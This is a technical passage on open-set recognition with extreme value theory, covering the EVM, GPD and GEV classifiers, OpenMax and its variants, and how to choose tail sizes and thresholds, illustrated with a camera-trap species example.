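An implementation can replace the factor of one half with an adjustable distance multiplier. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces λ in the first example from 5 to 4 and the accepted radius from 6.4 to 5.1. A stricter setting may suit face recognition, which Geng and colleagues mention as an application of the EVM. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) point out that only a fraction of the faces a real system processes belong to enrolled people, so it must be able to reject the rest. But the multiplier rescales every radius by the same factor, so a class far from the others still gets a larger region than a class with close neighbours.

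### The GPD and GEV classifiers

Vignotto and Engelke propose two classifiers that measure distances to the known data instead of the gaps between known classes. Both pool the known classes and determine only whether an input is known, so a separate classifier has to identify its class.

The GPD classifier is named after the generalised Pareto distribution. It finds the k training examples nearest to a new input, at distances D₁ to D_k, and the next nearest at distance D_(k+1). It then estimates the shape of the lower tail of the distances as

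ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(Dᵢ/D_(k+1))

The classifier multiplies this by p, the number of features. The result should be near −1 for an input surrounded by known examples and near 0 for one outside the known data.

With two features and k = 3, an input whose four nearest distances are 0.10, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20 has a pξ̂ of −0.72. If the distances are 5.00, 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15, pξ̂ is −0.04. The second input has no training example near it, so its nearest distances are almost equal. This example only illustrates the test, because three distances are far too few for a reliable estimate.

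An input that passes this test may still lie where known examples are very sparse. The classifier therefore estimates the radius of a ball around the input that would contain one training example on average, using the formula D_(k+1) × k^ξ̂, and rejects the input if the radius is too large. The radius is 0.13 for the first input and 5.04 for the second.

To set the two cut-offs, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training example in turn as if it were new and compute both quantities for it from the other examples. If the designer wants to reject at most 5% of known inputs, each cut-off excludes the most extreme 2.5% of the training examples. The method uses EVT to compute the two quantities and controls the false rejection rate by counting how many training examples each cut-off excludes.

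The GEV classifier, named after the generalised extreme value distribution, is simpler and has no tail size. It finds the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour and fits a Weibull distribution to these distances. It rejects a new input if, under the fitted distribution, the probability of a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the input's is below α, the desired false rejection rate. For a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, α = 0.05 gives a distance limit of 1.73. The accepted region is the union of balls of this radius around the training examples, so it is bounded.

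Here the false rejection rate does depend on the Weibull fit, which may be unreliable for two reasons. First, nearest-neighbour distances are not independent, although Vignotto and Engelke judge the dependence weak enough to ignore. Second, the theory gives a Weibull distribution for a fixed input, with a scale that depends on how dense the known data are around it. Distances from dense and sparse regions together therefore form a mixture of Weibull distributions, which a single Weibull curve may fit badly.

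Pooling the classes can hide a high false rejection rate for a rare one. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of roe deer and 50 of foxes, evenly spread over areas of the same size in a two-dimensional feature space. Nearest-neighbour distances among the foxes are about 4.5 times as large as those among the roe deer. A single distance limit that rejects 5% of all photographs would reject about 1% of the roe deer and 80% of the foxes. Vignotto and Engelke suggest training a separate classifier for each class when one distribution dominates the others, and rejecting an input only if every classifier rejects it.

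### Experiments on letters and digits

Jain and colleagues tested the P_I-SVM in 2014 on two standard data sets that researchers considered solved. They trained on 15 randomly chosen letters from LETTER and introduced as many as 11 others in testing. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained on 6 digits and introduced as many as 4 others. They repeated each experiment 20 times and compared F-measures.

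With all ten digits in both training and testing, an ordinary multi-class SVM had an accuracy of about 98%. If every class has the same number of test images, a classifier that cannot reject inputs can reach an accuracy of at most 58% with 11 unknown letters or 60% with 4 unknown digits. The P_I-SVM performed considerably better than the alternatives, including SVMs with a rejection threshold and the earlier EVT method based on exclusion. In a separate object detection test with 88 classes, its F-measure was 12 to 22% higher than that of the 1-vs-Set machine.

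The letter and digit tests favoured rejection methods by setting the threshold δ to half the openness of the test, which depended on how many unknown classes the evaluator had added. The threshold was zero with no unknown classes, 0.072 with 11 unknown letters and 0.067 with 4 unknown digits. In practice, a designer would not know how many unknown classes to expect. The tests also used the same δ for every method, although a value of 0.07 means something different for each calibration. Some of the P_I-SVM's lead may reflect a threshold that suited that method better than it suited the others.

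Rudd and colleagues used the same threshold rule in the OLETTER protocol, which also trains on 15 random letters, adds the other 11 in steps and repeats the test 20 times. The W-SVM did slightly better than the EVM, and the F-measures of both fell slowly as unknown letters were added. The F-measures of a calibrated nearest-neighbour classifier and an SVM with ordinary probability estimates fell much faster. The EVM stored fewer than half of the training points, while each SVM method stored more support vectors than there were training points, because the SVMs for different letters stored many of the same ones.

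The EVM also clearly outperformed the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm on ImageNet, where the number of known classes grew from 50 to 200 and each test included up to 200 unknown ones. Both methods used features from AlexNet, an early deep network usually trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet challenge. The network had therefore probably learned from labelled examples of the "unknown" classes, which may have made them easier to separate than classes new to the whole system.

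### Experiments with the GPD and GEV classifiers

Vignotto and Engelke repeated the OLETTER test in 2018 with their new GPD and GEV classifiers, the EVM, and a one-class SVM. The GPD classifier did best, the GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM, and the one-class SVM came last even though its settings were tuned with examples of unknown letters. All four methods used the openness rule to set their thresholds, so the experiment did not test whether the new classifiers keep the false rejection rate at a chosen level.

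Two other experiments compared the methods by AUROC, which requires no threshold. The first used an artificial problem designed to expose the EVM's weakness, with two features, three known classes and a well-separated unknown class. The second used thyroid data with 21 features, where healthy people were the only known class and sick people were the unknown class.

| Method | Artificial data | Thyroid data |
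|---|---|---|
| EVM | 0.853 | Not applicable |
| GPD classifier | 0.997 | 0.931 |
| GEV classifier | 0.999 | 0.897 |
| One-class SVM | Not tested | 0.912 |

The artificial problem confirms that the EVM can fail on an easy task when the unknown class is much closer to one known class than the known classes are to each other. It does not show how often this happens in real data, and the EVM was competitive on letters.

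On the thyroid data, the EVM could not run because there was no second known class to measure half-distances from. The differences between the other three methods are small. The test set contained 250 healthy and 250 sick people, which gives each AUROC a standard error of just over 0.01. Vignotto and Engelke reported the GPD classifier with the best of five tail sizes and the one-class SVM with its best settings, so both figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

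## Adding a rejection class to a deep network with OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, applies EVT calibration to a trained deep network. It replaces only the final softmax, which divides probability among the K known classes, with a function that divides it among K + 1 entries: the known classes and "unknown".

OpenMax works on the activation vector, the K class scores that the network computes just before the softmax. Bendale and Boult expect each class to produce a fairly consistent pattern of scores. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high score for hammerheads, fairly high scores for great white sharks and whales, and low scores for birds and baseballs.

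An input can score high for one class without the usual pattern of scores for related classes. Fooling images, for example, are synthetic pictures that look meaningless to people but that a network labels with near certainty. The procedure that generates them raises the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a fooling image has a probability of 1.0 for "baseball" under softmax and 0.00 under OpenMax.

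### Fitting one curve per class

Suppose the camera trap's network knows three animals, roe deer, red fox and badger, so its activation vectors have three numbers. The designer runs all the training photographs of roe deer through the network and keeps those that it labels correctly. The average of their activation vectors is the mean activation vector of the class. The designer then measures the distance from each of these photographs to the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances with libMR's FitHigh function. The result for class j is a curve

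F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j)

with shift τ_j, scale λ_j and shape κ_j. It is zero for distances up to τ_j and approaches 1 as the distance d grows. The designer repeats this for foxes and badgers.

The software that Bendale and Boult released includes an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images. The network labels 1,224 of them correctly, and the 20 of those farthest from the mean determine the curve. The network processes ten crops of each image, so each class has ten means and ten curves, and OpenMax averages the resulting probabilities.

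Activation vectors spread out more in some classes than in others, so each class gets its own curve instead of a shared distance limit. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably removes some of the most unusual roe deer before the designer fits the tail. If so, the curve starts too close to the mean, and the system will reject more new roe deer than the fit predicts.

A single mean may also represent a class badly. If roe deer in summer and winter coats form two clusters of activation vectors, the mean lies between them, in a region that may contain no roe deer vectors. Bendale and Boult reply that a network that recognises an object from every angle should produce similar activation vectors for all its views. They suggest using several means per class as future work.

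### Moving activation to the "unknown" entry

For a new photograph, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and revises the α highest, where the designer chooses α. Let v be the activation of the class ranked i-th and F the value of that class's Weibull curve at the photograph's distance from the class mean. OpenMax multiplies v by the weight

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F

The fraction (α − i)/α is the rank weight. For α = 3 it is 2/3 for the top class, 1/3 for the second and 0 for the third. OpenMax sums the activation it removes from the known classes, v(1 − ω) for each class, and assigns the sum to the "unknown" entry, so the total activation stays the same. A softmax over all K + 1 entries then gives the probabilities. The system rejects the photograph if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

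Suppose an image of a muntjac produces activations of 10 for roe deer, 4 for fox and 1 for badger. Its activation vector is far from the roe deer mean, with a Weibull value of 0.9, and even farther from the fox mean, with 0.99.

| | Roe deer | Red fox | Badger | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Softmax probability | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | – |
| Weibull value | 0.9 | 0.99 | not needed | – |
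| Rank weight | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| Weight ω | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| Revised activation | 4 | 2.68 | 1 | 7.32 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.955 |

Softmax assigns roe deer a probability close to 1, but OpenMax rejects the photograph. If the Weibull value for roe deer is 0.05 instead of 0.9, the revised activations are 9.67, 2.68 and 1, with 1.65 for "unknown". OpenMax then accepts the photograph as a roe deer with a probability of 0.999, which is slightly higher than the softmax probability because OpenMax has also reduced the activation of the fox.

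The decision changes when the Weibull value for roe deer passes 0.65. This threshold depends on the activations and on α. If the top activation is positive and all the others are zero, "unknown" has the highest score when the Weibull value exceeds α/(2(α − 1)), which is 0.75 for α = 3 and 0.56 for α = 10. For α = 2 the threshold is 1, which the Weibull value never exceeds, so "unknown" cannot have the highest score.

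The Weibull value gives a distance's position within the fitted tail, not among all roe deer. With 20 fitted distances and a good fit, a value of 0.56 corresponds to roughly the ninth-largest training distance. When one activation dominates and α = 10, OpenMax therefore does nearly the same thing as rejecting every input farther from the mean than that distance. The calibration matters more when several classes have high activations.

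### The weight formula in print and in code

The formula that Bendale and Boult printed differs from the one above. In their second algorithm, the weight is

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(‖x − τ‖/λ)^κ)

The exponential in the printed formula is one minus the Weibull distribution function, so it falls with distance. When α = 3, the weight of the top class is 1/3 for an input at the class mean and rises to 1 for an input far away. The formula therefore penalises typical inputs rather than distant ones, although the accompanying text describes the weight in terms of the Weibull distribution function, which rises with distance. The formula also measures distance from τ, the shift of the fitted curve, whereas the text uses the class mean.

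In the muntjac example, the printed formula reverses both decisions. With a Weibull value of 0.9 for roe deer, the system accepts the photograph as a roe deer with probability 0.995. With a value of 0.05, the system rejects it and gives "unknown" a probability of 0.86.

The conference version of Bendale and Boult's paper contains the same formula as the preprint, but the released code multiplies each activation by one minus the product of the rank weight and libMR's w-score, which rises with distance. The worked example follows the code.

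Later papers copied the error. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) prints the same exponential, and *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) uses one of the same form. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) correctly defines the weight as one minus the rank weight times the Weibull distribution function, but writes out that function as the falling exponential. Anyone who implements OpenMax from the papers should therefore check that a class gets a weight of 1 when the input's activation vector equals that class's mean.

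### The theorem about open space risk

Bendale and Boult offer a proof that OpenMax manages open space risk in activation vector space. The Weibull value rises with distance from the class mean, so one minus this value falls towards zero and can serve as a compact abating probability (CAP). They describe OpenMax as a weighted monotonic transformation of such scores. They then use their earlier theorems on CAP scores to conclude that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits the risk.

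The proof has gaps. Its claim that 1 − ω decreases with distance holds for the printed formula but not for the code. More seriously, the theorem about sums from Bendale and Boult's earlier paper requires fixed weights between 0 and 1. In OpenMax, the activations act as weights, and they change with the input, can be much larger than 1 and can be negative.

The conclusion is false when activations are negative. Suppose an input far from every class mean has activations of −10 for roe deer, −20 for fox and −30 for a third class, and all its Weibull values are practically 1. Multiplying −10 by the weight 1/3 raises the roe deer activation to −3.3. The "unknown" entry receives the difference of −6.7 and another −6.7 from the fox, so its activation is −13.3. OpenMax accepts the input as a roe deer with a probability above 0.9999. Each doubling of all three activations moves the input farther from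 the class means and raises the probability, so the accepted region is unbounded.

Ordinary training does not rule out negative activations, because softmax depends only on the differences between activations. Suppose the designer subtracts 12 from every activation in the muntjac example by changing the biases of the network's last layer. The class means shift by the same amount, so the Euclidean distances and Weibull values stay the same, as do the softmax probabilities. But the activations are now −2, −8 and −11, and OpenMax gives "roe deer" a probability of 0.94, whereas before the shift it gave "unknown" a probability of 0.95. OpenMax can therefore reject different inputs for two networks whose softmax probabilities are identical.

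The claim holds if we also require that no activation is ever negative and that α is at least 4. The "unknown" entry then has the highest activation for all inputs far enough from the class means, so the accepted region is bounded.

A simpler solution is to limit the distance directly, for example by also rejecting any input whose Weibull value for the predicted class exceeds 0.99. Every accepted input then lies within a fixed distance of a class mean, whatever the signs of the activations. Bendale and Boult considered using such a limit alone but thought it difficult to set because the right value depends on the unknown classes. Even a lenient limit would guarantee the bound, though, and OpenMax could still make the finer decisions.

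Bendale and Boult note that cosine distance does not give a CAP score. In their main experiment, they combined it with Euclidean distance, which, unlike cosine distance, grows without limit. The combination performed slightly better than either distance alone.

### From activation space back to photographs

Even with a sound bound on open space risk in activation space, we learn little about which photographs the system accepts. Bendale and Boult measure the risk there because pixel distances are a poor guide to novelty. An adversarial image, altered slightly to make the network mislabel it, is very close to an ordinary photograph in pixel space. They hoped to find a layer in which unknown, fooling and adversarial images are all outliers, but whether they are depends on what information about its input the network preserves.

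In the two-dimensional example, the roe deer score is the first coordinate and the fox score is its negative. A typical roe deer at (2, 0) and the distant input at (2, 1000) therefore have the same activation vector, (2, −2), so no rule that uses only activation vectors can separate them. But an input at (1000, 0) has the activation vector (1000, −1000), which any reasonable limit on the distance from the class mean would exclude.

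Magnifying an input, as Hein and colleagues did, usually widens the gaps between a deep network's class scores without limit. This also moves the activation vector away from every class mean, so a distance limit in activation space rejects the input once the magnification is large enough, which a softmax threshold cannot do. Deep networks can also map an unfamiliar input close to a class mean, and a distance limit does not help in that case.

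Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Some loss of information is unavoidable, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and an ImageNet network reduces them to 1,000 activations. Training also does little to preserve information that does not help separate the known classes. A network trained to distinguish roe deer from foxes and badgers can discard the information that distinguishes a roe deer from a muntjac. If it does, the muntjac's activation vector lands near the roe deer mean, its Weibull value is zero, and OpenMax accepts it as readily as softmax would.

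Yoshihashi and colleagues argue that the activation vector OpenMax uses is a poor basis for judging whether an input is a plausible member of a class, because supervised training optimises the vector to give the right class but does not encourage it to describe the input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise explains that the network has lost so much information by the layer that produces this vector that known and unknown inputs are hard to distinguish.

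Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the mean activation vector does not capture "fine-grained category differences" and that OpenMax will probably not reject an unknown class that is a close variant of a known one. One of their examples is a photograph of a subway train, which was not one of the known classes. Softmax labelled it a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised this to 0.64. They explain that such mistakes are why OpenMax rejects fooling images much better than real photographs of unknown classes.

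An adversary can exploit the same gap. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, altered twelve images, including two of pure noise, so that their activation vectors imitated the mean of a chosen class. OpenMax accepted the altered image as that class in about 95 to 100% of attempts, depending on the image, and the changes were mostly imperceptible. When the alterations aimed only for a high class score, 65 to 91% of attempts succeeded. OpenMax thus makes an attack harder if the attacker ignores the class means, but an attacker can also use those means as targets.

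One remedy is to give the rejector more information about the input. Yoshihashi and colleagues train a network both to classify photographs and to reconstruct them. Their method, CROSR, appends a compact code from each of several layers to the activation vector and measures the distance to the class mean in the combined space. Details that disappear before the last layer can therefore affect the distance. Training the network to reconstruct as well did not noticeably reduce its accuracy on known classes. But it learns to reconstruct only known classes, so the codes may not preserve the details that distinguish an unknown class.

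### The ImageNet test of 2016

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, which labels about 57% of ImageNet validation images correctly. The 80,000 test images consisted of 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that ImageNet's organisers had dropped before the 2012 competition, and 15,000 fooling images. AlexNet was trained on the 2012 classes, without labels from the 360 unknown classes, which made the test cleaner than those in which the network had already learned the "unknown" classes.

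With a tail size of 20 and α = 10, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Compared with the plain network, which cannot reject anything, the gain was 9,847 images, or 12.3 points. Bendale and Boult also trained a 1-vs-Set machine on the same activation vectors. Its F-measure was 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

The gains look less impressive because the accuracies they imply are low. If AlexNet labels 57.1% of the known images correctly and gets all 30,000 unknown images wrong because it cannot reject them, its accuracy over the whole test is about 36%. Softmax with a threshold then reaches about 44% and OpenMax about 48%. A system that rejected every image would score 37.5%, which is higher than AlexNet without rejection.

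Half of the images that the system should have rejected were fooling images, designed to get high confidence from a network with a softmax, so a threshold on that confidence is bound to do badly on them. The total of 3,450 is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenMax would help with a muntjac or a capercaillie. Nobody submits fooling images to a camera trap, so the result on the 360 unknown classes alone would be more relevant there, and Bendale and Boult describe rejection of those classes as much weaker.

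OpenMax also made new mistakes on known classes. It rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.999, and it changed the label of a police van from the correct class to "ambulance".

Bendale and Boult use unusual definitions to compute the F-measure. They count a correctly labelled known image as a true positive (TP), an incorrectly classified known image as a false positive (FP), and an unknown or fooling image that the system accepts as a false negative (FN). If known inputs count as positive, as is usual, an accepted unknown is a false positive. Swapping the FP and FN counts swaps precision and recall but does not change the F-measure, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

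The definition also leaves unclear whether a known image that the system rejects counts as incorrectly classified. If it does not, the system can raise its F-measure by rejecting known images that it would otherwise have mislabelled. These F-measures are therefore directly comparable with those from another paper only if both papers count such cases the same way.

### Generative OpenMax, MetaMax and later variants

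OpenMax derives the activation of its "unknown" entry from the known classes. Generative OpenMax instead trains the network on synthetic examples of the unknown. Ge and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. They generate mixtures of known classes and keep the images that an ordinary classifier does not assign to the main class in the mixture. They then train a new classifier on the K known classes plus these images as class K + 1, and apply the Weibull calibration as before.

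The method relies on the explicit assumption that unknown classes share features with the known ones, as an unfamiliar letter does with familiar letters. On handwritten digits and symbols, it correctly recognised nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown images than OpenMax did. On ImageNet photographs, Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement. Some of the mixtures were unrealistic objects, and others looked like a single known class. A mixture of roe deer and fox would also probably not resemble an unknown class such as the muntjac.

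MetaMax drops OpenMax's class means and distances. Lyu and colleagues object that OpenMax obtains only one distance from each training image, which leaves little data for fitting the tail. For the roe deer class, they fit the Weibull distribution to the activations of the other classes on roe deer photographs. With K classes, each photograph gives K − 1 values, although these are not independent because they come from the same photograph.

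For a new input, MetaMax leaves the highest activation unchanged and moves part of the next highest ones to the "unknown" entry. In the muntjac example with three revised classes, this entry could receive at most a third of the fox's activation, or 1.3. The roe deer activation would remain at 10, so MetaMax would accept the muntjac whatever the Weibull values were. MetaMax can choose "unknown" only when the lower activations are large compared with the top one, so it tests more for ambiguity than for distance. Its accepted region is also unbounded, since an input with activations of t, 0 and 0 is accepted for every positive t.

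Lyu and colleagues report that MetaMax consistently beat OpenMax on four image data sets. This result is compatible with the missing bound because each data set supplied both the known and the unknown classes, so the tests probably contained few inputs very far from the training data.

Two more recent methods also change what the calibration measures. PostMax, from 2024, divides the activations by the length of the network's feature vector and then uses a generalised Pareto distribution to turn the largest result into a probability. *GHOST* models each feature within a class as a normal distribution instead of using extreme value theory, and it reduces the class scores of inputs whose features deviate from this model. It has no settings to tune, whereas OpenMax needs values for the tail size, α and ε.

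## Choosing the tail size and threshold without examples of the unknown

Extreme value theory (EVT) gives the form of the fitted curve, but a designer who uses OpenMax or the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) still has to choose a distance, a tail size and a threshold. OpenMax also needs α, the number of classes whose activations it revises. Rudd and colleagues concede that the theory offers "no principled means of selecting the tail size". A mean excess plot can show where a tail starts to follow a generalised Pareto distribution, but not which tail size best separates known inputs from unknown ones.

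Even the choice of distance measure can decide whether a method works. The EVM needed cosine similarity on ImageNet features, but with that measure the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm rejected nearly every test image. Rudd and colleagues reported each method's results with the distance measure that suited it.

Designers usually choose the other settings in one of four ways. They can aim for a given false rejection rate on known data, hold out some known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones, use a formula based on how many unknown classes they expect, or tune on a sample of outside data. Only the false rejection target needs no assumption about unknown classes, but it doesn't control how often the system accepts unknown inputs as known.

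### Setting the threshold by false rejections

The designer can aim for a false rejection rate such as 5% by setting the threshold to reject that fraction of held-out known examples. Conformal methods turn this into a finite-sample guarantee.

With one class, the tail size then hardly matters, because a threshold on the fitted value is equivalent to a distance limit. The one exception is that a libMR curve fitted to the 20 largest of 1,000 distances is zero for all smaller distances, so no positive threshold on it can reject more than about 2% of similar photographs.

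A threshold shared by several classes can reject a much larger share of some classes than of others. If the designer fits the 20 largest distances of each class, a threshold of 0.5 on the fitted value rejects about ten photographs from each, which is 1% of a class with 1,000 photographs but 10% of a class with 100.

A method can have a low false rejection rate and still miss many unknown inputs. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, compared seven methods on a simulated chemical plant, where the unknown class was a fault absent from training. On average, each method wrongly rejected between 1.1% and 1.8% of known inputs. Their own method, which fits Weibull distributions to distances from several cluster centres per class, missed 1.28% of the unknown inputs. They reported average miss rates above 50% for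 the other methods. Their accuracy figures imply that the two best of these missed less than 50%, but still far more than 1.28%.

### Cross-class validation

Cross-class validation estimates misses as well, by treating some known classes as unknown. Suppose the camera trap's designer has labelled photographs of nine species.

1. Divide the nine species into three groups of three.
2. Hold out one group and fit the system on training photographs of the other six species.
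3. For each candidate combination of settings, run the system on new photographs of all nine species. It should label the six known species correctly and reject the three held-out ones. Record a score such as the F-measure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other groups held out.
5. Choose the settings with the best average score and refit the system on all nine species.

Bendale and Boult used a version of this procedure for the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, but they found the best radius in each fold and averaged the radii. Rudd and colleagues used three folds over 50 ImageNet classes to choose the EVM's threshold δ from values between 0.05 and 0.3. They also searched automatically for the best tail size between 100 and 32,000. Because each fold used only two-thirds of the data for training, they multiplied the best tail size by 1.5 before training the final system.

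Refitting on all nine species is a weak point because the settings that work best with six may not suit nine. The three added species can narrow the gaps between classes, which shrinks the EVM's accepted region even at the same threshold.

The network also must not have been trained on the held-out species, as in any fair benchmark. Otherwise, validation will probably select a threshold that is too lenient. Retraining the network for every fold avoids this but can take a lot of compute.

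### When the stand-ins are unlike the real unknowns

Cross-class validation assumes that future unknowns will resemble the held-out classes. If the held-out species are badgers and capercaillies, even a loose distance limit around the roe deer class may reject nearly all of them, so the designer has no reason to tighten it. The system could then classify a muntjac as a roe deer.

The chemical plant results show how much the choice of stand-in can matter. Li and colleagues tested OpenMax with the same known classes and three different unknown faults. The false rejection rate was 2.43% each time, but accuracy was 93% when the unknown fault was the loss of a feed, 70% when it was a random variation in cooling water temperature, and 54% when it was a fault of unspecified type. Validating the system only on the lost feed would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the other two faults.

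Large differences between folds are therefore an early warning. After deployment, the false rejection rate cannot reveal the problem because it does not depend on the unknown classes. Checking the rejected photographs is not enough either, since finding few unknown animals among them could mean that unknown animals are rare.

The designer has to check a large random sample of accepted photographs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 photographs show unknown species and the system rejects 5% of the known animals. If it misses 20% of the unknown animals, as validation suggested, a sample of 500 accepted photographs will contain about one unknown animal. If it actually misses 80%, the sample will contain about four. These counts are too close to tell apart reliably. In a sample of 2,000, the expected counts are about 4 and 17.

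### Formulas and outside examples

The rule from the letter recognition tests avoids the need for stand-ins by setting δ to half the openness, which depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. With roe deer and foxes as the known classes, δ is 0.05 for one unknown species and 0.21 for eight. For an EVM point with λ = 5 and κ = 4, this increase reduces the accepted radius from 6.5 to 5.6 units, whatever the extra species look like.

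For OpenMax, Bendale and Boult propose a grid search over the tail size, the parameter α and the final probability threshold ε. The search uses training images plus a sample of images from other classes, and the combination with the best F-measure is kept. They describe the aim as basic calibration, since nobody can optimise a threshold over all possible unknowns by experiment. They did not use fooling images to choose ε, which made the test on those images fairer. For their ImageNet experiment, they chose a tail size of 20 by repeating the estimation on small held-out sets.

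This kind of tuning weakens the claim that such methods need no knowledge of the unknown. The settings determine where rejection starts, and a designer who tunes them on stand-ins relies on a guess about what unknown inputs look like. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, say that OpenMax works without prior knowledge of unknown classes. That is true of its class means and Weibull curves, which come from known classes alone, but not of settings tuned this way. A method whose accepted region is bounded for every positive threshold still has that property after tuning.

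Gao and colleagues recognise drones from their radio signals, using a variant of OpenMax that also trains on generated examples of the unknown. They try several tail sizes on a validation set and keep the one that balances performance on known and unknown classes, which requires some examples that count as unknown. They call the tail size the only tunable setting, although their algorithm also takes α as an input. Li and colleagues instead use a predefined threshold and reserve all data from the unknown faults for testing. This keeps the test data out of the tuning, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

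### How the tail size changes the accepted region

In OpenMax, a larger tail leads to more rejections, and beyond a tail size of 20 the system rejects too many known images. Bendale and Boult's published curves show that the F-measure is less sensitive to α than to tail size. It drops when α is below 10 but barely changes above that, probably because lower-ranked classes have small activations.

In the EVM, a larger tail has the opposite effect and expands the accepted region. The tail consists of the nearest examples of other classes, so enlarging it adds examples that are farther away, which raises the fitted scale λ. Rudd and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the EVM's performance to the tail size. With λ = 5 and κ = 4, raising the threshold δ from 0.05 to 0.3 shrinks the accepted radius only from 6.6 to 5.2 units, whereas doubling λ doubles the radius.

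Rudd and colleagues used validation to select a tail size of 75 for letters and 33,998 for ImageNet, which are 0.5% and about half of the respective training examples. They call the ImageNet result counter-intuitive, but argue that boundary points can lie in many more directions in its 4,096-dimensional space than in the 16-dimensional letter data. They add that both choices come to 0.17 points per dimension per class. The ImageNet figure is correct for 50 classes. For letters, the figure is 0.18 if all 26 letters count, but 0.31 for the 15 known letters in the open-set test. Two data sets are also too few to establish a rule. The limit theorem covers the smallest distances and does not justify fitting a curve to half the data, so on ImageNet the Weibull distribution is better understood as a flexible curve whose width the designer tunes.

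### When most rejected inputs are known

How often a rejection is correct depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs, 1% of which show unknown species, and the system has a false rejection rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. It rejects 495 of the 9,900 photographs of known species and 80 of the 100 photographs of unknown species, so only 14% of the 575 rejected photographs show an unknown species. Catching all 100 unknowns would raise this share only to 17%, but lowering the false rejection rate to 1% with the same miss rate would raise it to 45%.

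Benchmarks usually contain many more unknown inputs than this. In the drone test by Gao and colleagues, 84% of the rejected signals came from unknown types. Their figures imply that about a fifth of the test signals were unknown and that the system rejected about 5% of the known ones. If only 1% of the signals were unknown and the error rates stayed the same, about 17% of the rejected signals would come from unknown types.

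The share of unknown inputs can also change which threshold looks best. If a designer holds out three of nine equally common species, a third of the validation photographs count as unknown. The table compares a strict and a lenient threshold, assuming the system correctly labels every known animal it accepts.

| Threshold | False rejection rate | Miss rate | F-measure, one-third unknown | F-measure, 1% unknown |
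|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 20% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Lenient | 1% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Cross-class validation would select the strict threshold, although the lenient one has the higher F-measure at the site. The designer can correct for this by weighting the held-out photographs less, so that their share of the total weight matches the share of unknown animals expected in use.

### Costs and a prior for unknown inputs

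The F-measure still weights false rejections and misses equally. Suppose instead that a miss is c times as bad as a false rejection. For 10,000 photographs with 1% unknown animals, the total weighted error is 495 + 20c with the strict threshold and 99 + 50c with the lenient one, so the strict threshold is better only if a miss is more than 13.2 times as bad as a false rejection. If 10% of the animals are unknown, this ratio falls to 1.2.

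The same reasoning gives a rule for individual inputs. Let P₀ be the probability that an input is unknown, given its features. If we ignore confusion between known classes, the expected loss is cP₀ for accepting the input and 1 − P₀ for rejecting it. The system should therefore reject the input when P₀ > 1/(1 + c).

Calculating P₀ requires a prior β, the share of all inputs that are unknown, and an assumption about how often unknown inputs have these features. If the features are 20 times as common among unknown inputs as among known ones, P₀ is 0.95 when β is 0.5, but only 0.17 when β is 0.01. If accepting an unknown input is as bad as rejecting a known one, the system should reject the input in the first case and accept it in the second.

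Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) base a risk score on such probabilities in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. Their prior divides 1 − β equally among the known classes and spreads β over a continuous range of unknown identities. The prior is "mixed" because it has both discrete and continuous parts; β itself is fixed at 0.5 throughout. They also assume that the feature vectors of unknown identities are spread uniformly over a sphere, again using the principle of indifference.

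For an accepted input, the score includes the probabilities that it is unknown and that it belongs to a different known class. For a rejected input, it includes the probability that the input is known, plus a penalty if its features are unreliable. A weight on each term sets how much it counts. Erlygin and colleagues use the score to choose which decisions a person should review first, while the recogniser's acceptance threshold stays fixed. Their experiments therefore do not test a threshold derived from such weights and a prior. In their simplified calculation, changing β would change how many inputs have a P₀ above a threshold such as 1/(1 + c), but not the order of inputs by P₀.

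The weights strongly affect the results. On one face recognition benchmark, tuning them on labelled errors raised ranking quality from 0.44 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But the tuned weights reflect the mix of errors in the validation data. On a set of Yahoo Answers questions, almost all the errors were false rejections. The tuned score detected these well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for accepted unknowns was 0.20, much worse than chance. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to how much each type of error matters in the application, but they did not test what happens when this differs from the priorities used in validation.

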